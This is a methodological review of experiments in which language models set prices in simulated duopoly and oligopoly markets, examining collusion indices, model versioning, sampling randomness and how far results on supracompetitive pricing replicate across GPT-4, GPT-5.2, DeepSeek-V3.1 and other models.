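# Reproducibility of Language-Model Pricing Experiments: Model Changes, Sampling Randomness and Small Samples

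## What a pricing experiment measures and what it means to repeat it

Firms have used software to set prices for decades, and some now use large language models (programs that are trained on text and answer written instructions). Competition authorities worry that pricing programs might set prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, and in this broad sense the term does not imply a breach of the law.

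Data from real markets seldom settle whether this happens, since outsiders rarely know a firm's costs or how its pricing software works. Researchers therefore simulate a small market, where they know everything about costs and demand, and let programs compete in it. Several such experiments have found high prices when language models do the pricing. How reliable these findings are depends partly on whether repeating the experiments produces the same results. Repeating them is difficult because most of the models run on a provider's machines, the provider can change or withdraw them, and the same question may get different answers each time.

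### The simulated market

The standard market comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which used it to study an older kind of learning program. Two firms sell products that are similar but not identical. In each period, both firms set prices simultaneously, a formula calculates sales from the two prices, and each firm then sees what the other charged. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A run is one complete market, from the first period to the last.

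The formula is logit demand, a common way to model buyers who choose among a few products and may also buy nothing. Firm 1's share of the buyers is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ ( exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products look to buyers. As μ shrinks towards zero they become perfect substitutes, and the cheaper one takes nearly all the sales. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its sales, where c is the cost of one unit:

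π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁

Calvano and colleagues set a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and later studies have often kept these values.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the Bertrand–Nash price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price, and any price above it is supracompetitive. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives a Bertrand–Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925 for the standard duopoly.

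If both firms charge 1.473, the formulas give each firm 47 percent of the buyers and a profit of 0.223. If both charge 1.925, more than a quarter of the buyers buy from neither firm, yet each firm's profit rises to 0.337. But if one firm then cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.925, the first earns 0.412 and the second only 0.195. High prices therefore need an explanation, because each firm has an immediate reason to abandon them.

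The benchmark prices depend on the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) applies the same formulas to four firms, which lowers the Bertrand–Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. A price of 1.40 is therefore below the Bertrand–Nash price with two firms but above it with four.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 set prices in this market. In such an experiment, the researchers' program sends the model a text every period. The text gives the goal of long-run profit, the unit cost, recent prices, and the firm's own sales and profits. It never includes the demand formula. The model has no memory between calls, so the researchers ask it to write plans and insights along with its price, and they paste these notes into the next period's text.

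Describing the market in text requires choices that the formulas leave open. Multiplying every price by ten makes no difference to the economic analysis or to the learning programs in the earlier study, but it might affect a language model, so Fish and colleagues varied the currency scale between runs. They also multiplied quantities by 100 because "80.4 units sold" seemed more natural for a model to read than "0.804". Anyone repeating the experiment has to match these details as well as the economics.

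### The collusion index

To compare results across markets, researchers rescale them. The collusion index of Calvano and colleagues is

Δ = (average profit − Bertrand–Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Bertrand–Nash profit)

so that 0 stands for the competitive outcome and 1 for the monopoly outcome. They take the average once the programs' behaviour has settled.

If both firms end up charging 1.70, each sells to 43.5 percent of the buyers at a margin of 0.70, for a profit of 0.304. The index is (0.304 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. A price index built the same way gives (1.70 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.50. The market looks more collusive when measured by profit than by price because profit rises steeply just above the Bertrand–Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price.

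Comparing a price index with a profit index can make a replication appear to have failed when it hasn't. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the market of Calvano and colleagues and found a price index of 0.668. The original study's profit index was about 0.85 at its main setting. Prices in the rebuilt market averaged about 1.775, and two firms that both charge that price have a profit index of about 0.87, close to the original result.

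When prices are far above the monopoly price, the profit index and the price index can have opposite signs. If both firms charge 2.40, so many buyers leave that each firm earns 0.201, less than under competition. The profit index is then about −0.19 and the price index about 2.05. Lee reports both indices because a negative profit index can come from prices that are too low or much too high, and only the low prices are good for buyers.

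Neither index shows why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when firms sustain them by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, and they warn that high prices alone might come from programs that failed to find a better strategy. So in a separate test, after a market had settled, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period and observed how its rival responded.

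### What happens in a call to a served model

A served model runs on the provider's computers, and researchers reach it over an interface, usually called an API (application programming interface). The researcher's program sends a request with the name of a model, the text and a few settings. The model returns text, and the program picks out the price.

The model name may refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will not change, though the researcher has to take the provider's word for this. Fish and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 dated 0613. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version without notice. Lee lists the names that the four providers accepted in September 2026, including gpt-5-nano and claude-haiku-4-5. A later reader cannot tell from an undated name alone which version answered.

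Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every candidate token, and the software then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. This formula has the same form as logit demand, with T in place of μ. With two candidates whose scores differ by 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. This share approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. In a pricing experiment, the token drawn may be a digit of the price itself.

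Researchers can often, but not always, set the temperature. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models rejected every value except 1, so he left the setting out of all his requests and relied on the default, which the providers' documentation gave as 1.0.

A seed is a number that fixes the random draws. On a researcher's own computer, the same program with the same seed normally makes the same draws every time. When the model runs on a provider's servers, a seed works only if the provider supports one. Even then, the provider's code, hardware and any text filters can vary, and the researcher neither sees nor controls them. The same is true of how the servers group requests from many customers, which can alter the rounding in the calculations and occasionally change which token is chosen.

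A single different token matters more in a pricing experiment than in a one-off question. If a firm sets a price of 1.85 in one run and 1.80 in another, that difference enters the history that both firms receive in the next period, and their notes may mention the price for many periods after that. A run of 300 periods with two firms takes 600 calls, and each call depends on earlier ones. Two runs with identical settings can therefore diverge widely, so a researcher can hope to repeat only the spread of outcomes over many runs.

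### Four kinds of repetition

*A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) distinguishes reproducibility, which is tested on the same data, from replicability, which is tested on new data. Applying this distinction to pricing experiments gives four kinds of repetition, and a failure means something different in each.

The most modest kind of repetition is to rerun the analysis on saved outputs. Another researcher takes the recorded prices, recomputes the index and repeats the statistical tests. If the numbers do not match, the fault lies in the calculation, the files or the description of the method, and the mismatch is not evidence about language models. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published work, led a study of 110 articles from economics and political science journals that require authors to share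 data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports a successful reproduction rate of 85 percent. The rest had incomplete files, or code that did not run or gave inconsistent results. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce one study's results. Teams that received the code did better, verifying 95.7 percent of the results, compared with 89.3 percent for teams that had only a description.

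A researcher can also run the same code on the same snapshot. For an ordinary simulation, this is almost the same as redoing the analysis, because the code and the seed regenerate the data. With a served model, it produces new data, so in Dreber and Johannesson's terms it is a replication. If the high prices do not return, there are at least three possible explanations: the original runs were unusual draws, the provider changed something behind an unchanged name, or the published account leaves out a setting that mattered. The rerun alone cannot distinguish between them. If the first team saved its prompts and answers, a second team can narrow them down by sending one of the old prompts many times and checking whether the old answer is among the common ones.

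Running the same design on another model tests how far the finding extends. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) did this for the older learning programs by putting a more modern one into the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues. High prices could emerge within about 50,000 periods instead of roughly a million, and in 36 percent of the simulations the punishments that the programs had learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. If high prices fail to appear with a new model, that limits the original claim without refuting it, because the result still holds for the original model. The reason may simply be that the new model is bad at pricing, so some researchers first check whether a model can find a profitable price when it has no competitor (a monopoly screening test).

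The last possibility is to test the same claim in another design. Fish and colleagues did this when they moved from price competition to auctions, where the models submit bids. If the claim holds in both designs, the evidence for it is much stronger, because a quirk of one market or prompt is unlikely to explain both results. A failure is harder to interpret here than in any other kind of repetition, because the claim may be narrower than people thought or the new design may measure something else.

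### A case where the whole algorithm is public

The program that Calvano and colleagues studied uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each row of the table stands for a situation, here the two prices of the previous period, and each column for a price the firm could charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Every cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

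new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. In period t, the program picks a price at random with probability exp(−βt) and otherwise picks the price with the highest value, so it experiments often at first and hardly at all later. A run stops once neither firm's highest-value price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods. The full description of the algorithm also includes the starting values of the table and the list of 15 prices.

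Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α with 100 values of β, running each combination 1,000 times, and the average profit index ranged from 70 to 90 percent. They placed their code in a public archive as *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (2020). Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the code from Fortran into Python and ran it again. The Python version also produced a profit index of 70 to 90 percent, and a forced price cut was again followed by a short price war and then a recovery.

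A translation of this kind does not need the original random numbers. Individual runs may differ, but the rules determine how often each outcome occurs, so the average over 1,000 runs varies little. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the index averaged 0.849 with a standard deviation of 0.112 between runs, so the standard error of the average was about 0.004. If Schildknecht's figures had differed greatly from the originals, the cause would have been a mistake in one of the two programs or some difference between them, which a reader could have found by comparing the code.

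Public code also lets researchers who agree that a result exists debate what it means. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, confirmed both the high prices and the price war, and then froze the programs to examine them. A forced price increase set off the same apparent punishment as a price cut. The best possible deviation against each frozen rival raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, so the apparent punishment did not make deviating unprofitable. In their reading, the high prices are real, but the punishment does not deter deviation. They could establish this because they had each program's full table, and they have published the tables and seeds so that others can check.

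A researcher who uses a model hosted by its provider can publish the market code, the prompts, the settings and every answer the model gave, but not the model itself. Nobody outside OpenAI can rewrite GPT-4 in another programming language to check whether the experiment produces the same prices. Other researchers have to run the experiment again on the provider's copy, which they can do only while the provider keeps it running.

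## Repetitions of the GPT-4 experiment on other models

Fish and colleagues ran their GPT-4 market 21 times under each of two instruction texts: P1, which stresses profit, and P2, which mentions that lower prices increase sales volume. Each run lasted 300 periods. Prices ended above the Bertrand–Nash price under both texts, P1 led to higher prices than P2, and profits under P1 came close to the monopoly level. A repetition on another model may confirm one of these findings and contradict another.

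Three repetitions stay close to the original design but use models other than GPT-4. The original team ran one, a single researcher ran another, and the consultancy Keystone ran the third.

### High prices on a newer OpenAI model

In February 2026, about two years after collecting the GPT-4 data, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, in the same duopoly. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The team set its reasoning effort, which controls how much of this preliminary text it writes, to "high". They made 21 runs, all with P1.

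The table gives prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Profits are per firm, on the scale shown to the models. On that scale, two firms earn 22.29 each at the Bertrand–Nash price and 33.75 each at the monopoly price. The index values use the rounded benchmark prices of 1.47 and 1.92.

| | Mean | Median | Index from the mean | Index from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.79 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
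| Profit | 27.19 | 29.19 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Fish and colleagues describe both price and profit as about halfway between competition and monopoly, and they conclude that algorithmic collusion persists in the newer model. The halfway description fits the medians, but the means are further apart, with a price index of 0.71 and a profit index of 0.43. A few runs with very high prices raised the mean price above its median, and a few with poor profits lowered the mean profit below its median.

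These may well be the same runs. Suppose that 18 markets end at a price of 1.70 and three at 2.33. The median price is then 1.70 and the mean is 1.79, as with GPT-5.2. At 2.33, so many buyers stay away that each firm earns only 23.2, compared with 30.4 at 1.70. The mean profit drops to 29.4 while the median stays at 30.4. The three expensive markets make the group look more collusive by mean price but less so by mean profit.

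GPT-5.2's mean profit was lower than in this example, so a few overpriced markets probably don't account for all the variation. The two firms in a market may have charged different prices, or prices may have kept moving during the last 50 periods. The mean price is a poor guide to how much the firms gained, since two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, well above the 27.19 that GPT-5.2 averaged.

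Under P1, GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4, which had earned close to the monopoly profit. Under P2, which produced lower prices, GPT-4 had averaged a price of 1.689 and a profit of 28.62. GPT-5.2 under P1 charged somewhat more than that on average and earned slightly less.

The repetition with GPT-5.2 changed the prompt layout as well as the model. A request to a served model can contain a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the message to answer. The team had put everything into a single user prompt for GPT-4, but for GPT-5.2 they moved P1 into the system prompt and left the market data in the user prompt. Providers generally train their models to prioritize the system prompt, so the same wording may have had more influence there.

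The team also used a newer memory architecture, and memory affects how well a model prices. In a market without a competitor, GPT-4 settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when the team erased them. The lower level with GPT-5.2 could therefore come from the model, the position of the instruction, the memory or some combination of these.

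The test supports one of the original findings, that prices under P1 end above the competitive level. The team did not run GPT-5.2 with P2, so the test does not show whether the wording of the instruction still matters.

### The effect of the wording

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with both texts to get a baseline for testing antitrust measures. Garra found GPT-4 too expensive and looked for a substitute among Gemma-3-27B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3 failed the monopoly screening test, in which a model sets prices without a competitor. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed, and Garra used it for everything that followed. The two are successive versions of one model, so an update can change whether a model is fit for the experiment.

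DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave, so anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 and run it. Garra did not have enough and paid the hosting company DeepInfra to run the model. The experiments, including those on antitrust measures, cost roughly $100 in total.

Garra kept the original prompts, price-history format, notes and interaction between the firms. As in the original, there were 21 runs per text, 300 periods per run and three currency scales, and the results came from the last 50 periods.

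With DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p = 0.00006) and higher total profits (p = 0.00005), according to Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally. In the original GPT-4 experiment, the price difference was just as clear (p < 0.00001), but the profit difference was significant only at the 0.05 level. The profit difference was probably clearer in the repetition because DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly set prices in the lower range, where profit rises steeply with price, whereas GPT-4 under P1 sometimes priced above the monopoly level.

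DeepSeek-V3.1 did not reproduce the price level found with GPT-4. GPT-4 had produced supracompetitive prices under both P1 and P2, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did so only under P1. Under P1, 16 of 21 runs (76 percent) ended above the Bertrand–Nash price, and one (about 5 percent) ended above the monopoly price. Under P2, the average price was below the Bertrand–Nash price, only 29 percent of runs ended above it, and none ended above the monopoly price.

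Garra gives exact average prices for the seven runs per text in which one currency unit equalled one unit of the formulas. They are 1.730 under P1 and 1.398 under P2, or price indices of 0.57 and −0.17. The P1 average is close to GPT-5.2's median of 1.72. The average across all P1 runs may be lower, however, because all seven of these runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price, compared with 9 of the 14 P1 runs at the other two currency scales. A test found no significant difference between the scales (p = 0.39 for P1), but with seven runs per scale it could easily have missed one.

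A price of 1.398 is hard to explain as competition. If both firms charge it, each earns 19.0, about 15 percent less than at the Bertrand–Nash price. If its rival stays at 1.398, either firm could earn more by raising its price, but the calculated gain is only 1 percent even at its best price, about 1.44. P2 instructs the model to consider aggressive options and states that a lower price sells more. A model that followed these instructions literally could settle slightly below the competitive price, because raising its price alone would barely increase its profit.

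Fish and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 kept prices high to avoid price wars, and this explanation replicated less well. They estimated how a firm's price depends on its own previous price and on its rival's. Following a rival's price up and down is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. The coefficient on the rival's price was 0.103 under P1 and 0.022 under P2, so the response was stronger under the text that led to higher prices. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found the reverse order, with 0.077 under P1 and 0.165 under P2.

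Each of these gaps is only about 1.7 standard errors, so neither study alone establishes which text produces the stronger response. The difference between the two studies is clearer, at about 2.4 standard errors, so the link between a steeper response and higher prices does not seem to be general.

DeepSeek-V3.1 also held its own prices much more steadily than GPT-4. The coefficient on a firm's own previous price was 0.919 under P1, compared with 0.484 for GPT-4. Garra observed that prices often settled by about period 150, so an analysis of periods 101 to 300 mostly covers firms that had stopped adjusting. In periods 2 to 150, the responses to the rival were far stronger, at 0.329 under P1 and 0.526 under P2, and the response under P2 was still the larger of the two.

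The models' notes are more favourable to the original explanation. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in GPT-4's plans, and a text classifier placed 221 of them closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Garra found 1,610 such sentences. P1 accounted for 73.5 percent of those about avoidance, and P2 for 69.7 percent of those about starting or escalating a war. These percentages imply that only a little over half of the 1,610 sentences were about avoidance, but Garra used a different program to classify them, so this share is not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

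For GPT-4, the stronger evidence came from an intervention in which the team replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the model then charged more. Garra could not afford the extra runs for this step. DeepSeek-V3.1's notes therefore show that caution about price wars and high prices go together under P1, but not that the caution raised the prices.

### Whether the high prices last

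The Keystone test appears to contradict the original. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, and reported that prices converged to the competitive level. They used the original demand parameters and the P1 text, with British spelling, but extended each run from 300 to 3,000 periods. They made eight runs with each model.

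This blog post, written soon after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, has not gone through peer review, and it describes its experiment as small in scale. The runs are longer than the GPT-4 runs, but this does not make up for how few there are. The 16 duopoly runs required 96,000 model calls, almost four times as many as the 42 GPT-4 runs, but produced fewer than half as many independent markets.

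In the screening runs, which had no competitor in the market, GPT-4o found the monopoly price 33 percent of the time and o3-mini 100 percent. The post shows eight runs for each model, but eight runs can't give a rate of 33 percent, because two successes would be 25 percent and three would be 37.5 percent. Either the rate comes from a different number of runs or one of the figures is wrong.

GPT-4o did poorly, whatever the exact rate. When it found the monopoly price, it needed 300 to 500 periods. Fish and colleagues had also screened GPT-4 without a competitor before they chose it for the duopoly, and it came close to the best price within 100 periods in all three runs. GPT-4o would not have met that standard. Its failure to keep prices high in the duopoly is weak evidence about collusion, since it often failed to find a profitable price even without a competitor. GPT-4o also sometimes failed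 to reach the competitive price within 3,000 periods, so the reported convergence does not describe all of its runs.

The o3-mini runs are more informative because the model found the monopoly price within 50 periods when it was the only seller, so a lack of skill does not explain its behaviour in the duopoly. Bagaria and colleagues report that in the duopoly it tried different prices, gradually lowered them and reached the competitive level after 500 to 700 periods.

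The GPT-4 experiment stopped at period 300. If o3-mini's runs had stopped there too, its prices would not yet have reached the competitive level, and the researchers might have reported supracompetitive prices. A direct comparison would require o3-mini's average price over periods 251 to 300, but the post gives only graphs and approximate times. The published evidence from the Keystone test does not contradict what Fish and colleagues measured.

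GPT-4's prices might have been stable when the experiment ended, or they might have been falling slowly. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one fixed time horizon. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.2, which they also observed for 300 periods. Keystone suggests that more capable models are less prone to high prices. The GPT-5.2 results seem to contradict this, but a run of 300 periods cannot rule out a later decline. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides some evidence against a later decline, because its prices had mostly settled by period 150 and were still above the competitive level under P1 at period 300.

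In a longer run, the early periods also drop out of the model's input, which contains only the last 100 periods. By period 600, its only record of the early price experiments is what it has carried forward in its notes. If o3-mini lowered its prices between periods 300 and 700, it did so using recent prices and repeatedly rewritten notes. A different memory design might have led to a faster decline, or to none.

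A slow decline matters more when firms change their prices less often. A seller who updates prices hourly gets through 500 to 700 periods in three to four weeks. With daily updates, that takes 16 to 23 months, and buyers pay too much for most of that time. Bagaria and colleagues similarly argue that in industries with infrequent price changes, prices could stay high in the short term before competition brings them down.

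### What returned and what changed along with the model

Two further experiments from 2026 are relevant to these results, although neither is a strict repetition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) built what they call Fish-style agents, which receive the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price in every period. These agents kept prices high in a market with differentiated products, as in the original experiment. They also did so in a market with identical products, where the Bertrand–Nash price equals the unit cost. The second market is a harder test because an agent that undercuts its rival even slightly wins all the sales.

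When Bichler and colleagues instead gave the models summaries of past results and asked them for a set of probabilities over prices only every 25 or 50 periods, the prices of two such agents moved towards the competitive level. How a model receives its history and returns its price can therefore affect the outcome, so the new memory architecture in the GPT-5.2 test could have affected that test's result.

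The other experiment differs more from the original. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) used a different simulation framework, ran it in English and Portuguese, and found that prices in a duopoly settled above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Communication between the agents strengthened this effect, and the language also affected the results. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, so this experiment supports the broad claim about high prices but cannot confirm any particular GPT-4 result.

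The table compares the three closer repetitions with the findings for GPT-4.

| Finding with GPT-4 | Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Bagaria and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices above the Bertrand–Nash price under P1 | Returned on average | Returned in 76% of runs | Did not last with o3-mini; mixed with GPT-4o |
| Higher prices under P1 than under P2 | Not tested | Returned | Not tested |
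| Prices above the Bertrand–Nash price under P2 | Not tested | Did not return on average | Not tested |
| Profits close to the monopoly level under P1 | Did not return | Did not return | Did not return |
| Stronger response to the rival under P1 than under P2 | Not tested | Order reversed | Not tested |
| Changes besides the model | Position of the instruction, memory | Hosting company | Length and number of runs |

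Garra's comparison is the cleanest of the three because the prompts, the notes and the length of the runs stayed the same. The lower prices most likely come from the model itself, although the way DeepInfra serves it could also contribute. Only Garra tested both texts, so the evidence here that the wording matters outside GPT-4 comes from a single model.

The Keystone test differed from the GPT-4 experiment in both the model and the number of periods, and the authors name both as possible reasons for the different result. Comparing the test's two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, avoids part of this problem because they ran for equally long. This comparison shows that models differ in how quickly they reach the competitive price, but not whether GPT-4 would have reached it too.

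Longer runs of Garra's experiment would be an inexpensive way to separate the two. Garra's 84 duopoly runs, including those on antitrust measures, took about 50,000 calls. At the same price per call, extending the 42 baseline runs to 3,000 periods would cost around $500. The longer runs would show whether DeepSeek-V3.1's prices under P1 stay high after the point where o3-mini's had fallen to the competitive level.

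## Experiments that compare several models or set-ups

Most repetitions of the GPT-4 duopoly changed something besides the model, so it is hard to tell what caused a different result. An experiment that puts several models into the same market, with the same prompt and memory, avoids much of this problem. In an early study from 2024, described by Lee, Lin and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, choose quantities instead of prices. Each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Lee's own 2026 experiment compares models from four providers.

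### Four models in the same market

Lee used each provider's cheapest model: Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. He set each to do as little reasoning as its interface allowed. Four firms competed in the logit market, where the Bertrand–Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Every period, each firm's model received a shortened version of P1, a table of the last 20 periods, and its own notes of at most 80 words.

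Lee tested 11 market compositions. In four of them, all firms used the same model. In another six, two models ran two firms each, and in the last, every firm used a different model. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods, which took 176,000 calls in total, and measured the last 50 periods of each run.

The table covers the markets with a single model. A run counts as near-monopoly if its profit index is at least 0.6, and as overpriced if its average price is more than 0.30 above the monopoly price.

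| Model | Mean profit index | Median profit index | Mean price | Near-monopoly runs | Partly collusive runs | Runs near Bertrand–Nash | Overpriced runs | Runs below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | −0.15 | −0.34 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

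Claude markets captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini markets 72 percent, DeepSeek markets 24 percent and GPT markets none. None of the 20 GPT runs ended near the Bertrand–Nash benchmark, although GPT's index of −0.15, taken alone, suggests a market slightly more competitive than that benchmark. In 14 of the runs, prices ended between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price, and in two they fell below cost. The other four runs earned close to the monopoly profit.

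Gemini's mean is lower than its median because of the four overpriced runs. Probably only two of these stayed at 3.00, Gemini's opening price in every run. Lee writes that all four did, but this does not fit his other figures. A run in which four firms all charge 3.00 has a profit index of −0.40. With four such runs, the mean could reach 0.72 only if the other 16 earned the full monopoly profit, and then the median would be 1. Lee also counts 18 of the 20 Gemini runs as earning well above the Bertrand–Nash profit.

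Because the outcomes fall into separate clusters, Lee used non-parametric tests, which do not assume that the runs follow a particular distribution. A comparison of averages, such as Garra's t-test, can depend heavily on how many of the 20 runs happened to fall in each cluster. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the ranking of the runs by profit index. It compares every Claude run with every GPT run, 400 pairs in all, and counts how often the Claude run has the higher index. The Claude run was higher in about 85 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if the models behaved alike.

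After correction for six comparisons, Claude and Gemini each differed clearly from DeepSeek and GPT (p between 0.001 and 0.021). Claude and Gemini did not differ from each other (p = 0.62), and the gap between DeepSeek and GPT was uncertain (p = 0.08). The tests rank runs by profit, which places an overpriced run below a competitive one, so they cannot replace the counts in the table.

Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten, on 16 and 17 September 2026. The profit index of the DeepSeek markets was 0.04 in the first batch and 0.43 in the second. This gap is as large as the difference between DeepSeek and GPT over 20 runs. It may be due to chance (p = 0.10), though Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight. The difference between Claude and GPT was much steadier, with indices of 0.75 and −0.14 on the first day and 0.84 and −0.15 on the second.

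Much of the difference between the models arose in the first 30 periods. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Their prices then fell and largely settled. After period 30, Gemini changed its price in 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next period only about one time in five. Calvano and colleagues use a stricter definition of collusion that requires firms to punish price cuts, and it is doubtful that these markets meet it.

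The notes are weak evidence against the original team's explanation that GPT-4 set high prices to avoid price wars. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its notes and Claude in only 4 percent, but Claude's markets were far more profitable. The evidence is weak because counting mentions does not separate notes about avoiding a price war from notes about starting one.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. His data support this for four particular models in one set-up, but not for the providers whose names he uses as labels. "GPT" in his results means gpt-5-nano with minimal reasoning, whereas GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort settled about halfway between competition and monopoly in the duopoly. Lee did not run a monopoly screening test. The plans of gpt-5-nano contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the rivals' prices, so its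 drift may reflect a lack of skill more than any attitude to competition.

### Markets that mix models

Mixing models made no clear difference on average. The profit index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets (p = 0.38). Lee cites a similar result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a quantity-setting duopoly. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

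The averages hide large differences between mixtures. Gemini and DeepSeek together reached an index of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 in their separate markets. Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33, compared with 0.52, and all four models together reached 0.02, compared with 0.40. Lee attributes the pattern to Gemini's high opening price, since markets that start at higher prices also tend to freeze at higher prices. The evidence for any single mixture is weak, because none of the seven effects was significant in his main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the two batches.

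The result for stability is much stronger. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT firms settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Two GPT firms were enough to keep prices changing even when the other two firms used Gemini, although markets with only Gemini firms settled in 19 of 20 runs.

Firms in mixed markets also earned unequal profits. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms charged six cents less on average and had a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. A study that measured only one model's profits would therefore get a different result depending on which model it chose.

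### Separating skill from tendency

A model may set low prices because it tends to compete or because it is bad at pricing. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency and pricing ability separately. All three researchers who ran the GPT-4 experiment worked on the paper, which turns that experiment's pricing game into a standard test called Collusiveness versus Competitiveness. It is one of three "litmus tests", which measure how a model trades off conflicting aims when no answer is objectively correct.

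Each test produces three scores. The litmus score records the trade-off, here between collusive and competitive pricing. The reliability score measures how consistent the model's choices are, to separate a stable tendency from noise. The competency score measures how well the model does in the same or a very similar task when it has a single, clear goal. Because the competency score is graded, it keeps weaker models in the comparison and lets readers judge how much weight to give their prices, whereas the monopoly screening test only admits or excludes a model.

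The team tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally had higher competency and reliability scores, and the vast majority of recent ones did well on both. Newer models also tended to do better in a separate pricing benchmark, in which one seller has 100 periods to learn unknown demand.

If an old model and a new one set different prices, the newer model may just be better at finding profitable prices. A difference between two recent models that both score well on competency and reliability is more likely to reflect a difference in tendency.

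Fish and colleagues repeated another litmus test, on patience, with 36 versions of the prompt to see how much wording matters, and the scores barely changed. Wording did matter in pricing, where P1 and P2 led to clearly different prices with both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The patience test consists of separate questions, whereas each answer in a pricing run feeds into later ones.

### What the model sees

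Bichler and colleagues mostly kept the model fixed, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and varied how it took part in the market. Their two main set-ups led to very different prices when the firms sold identical products. The unit cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay up to 0.36. Agents built like those in the GPT-4 experiment left buyers 15 percent of the gains from trade, which implies an average selling price of about 0.32. Agents that received summaries and issued sets of probabilities left buyers 95 percent, which implies a price of about 0.11. The first result rests on five runs of 300 periods, and the second on ten runs of 2,000 periods for each of two versions.

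The set-ups differ in more than the format of the history and the answer. Only the agents built like those in the GPT-4 experiment see the rival's prices and can name any price. The others must choose from 21 prices, and one version of them uses a neutral prompt instead of P1.

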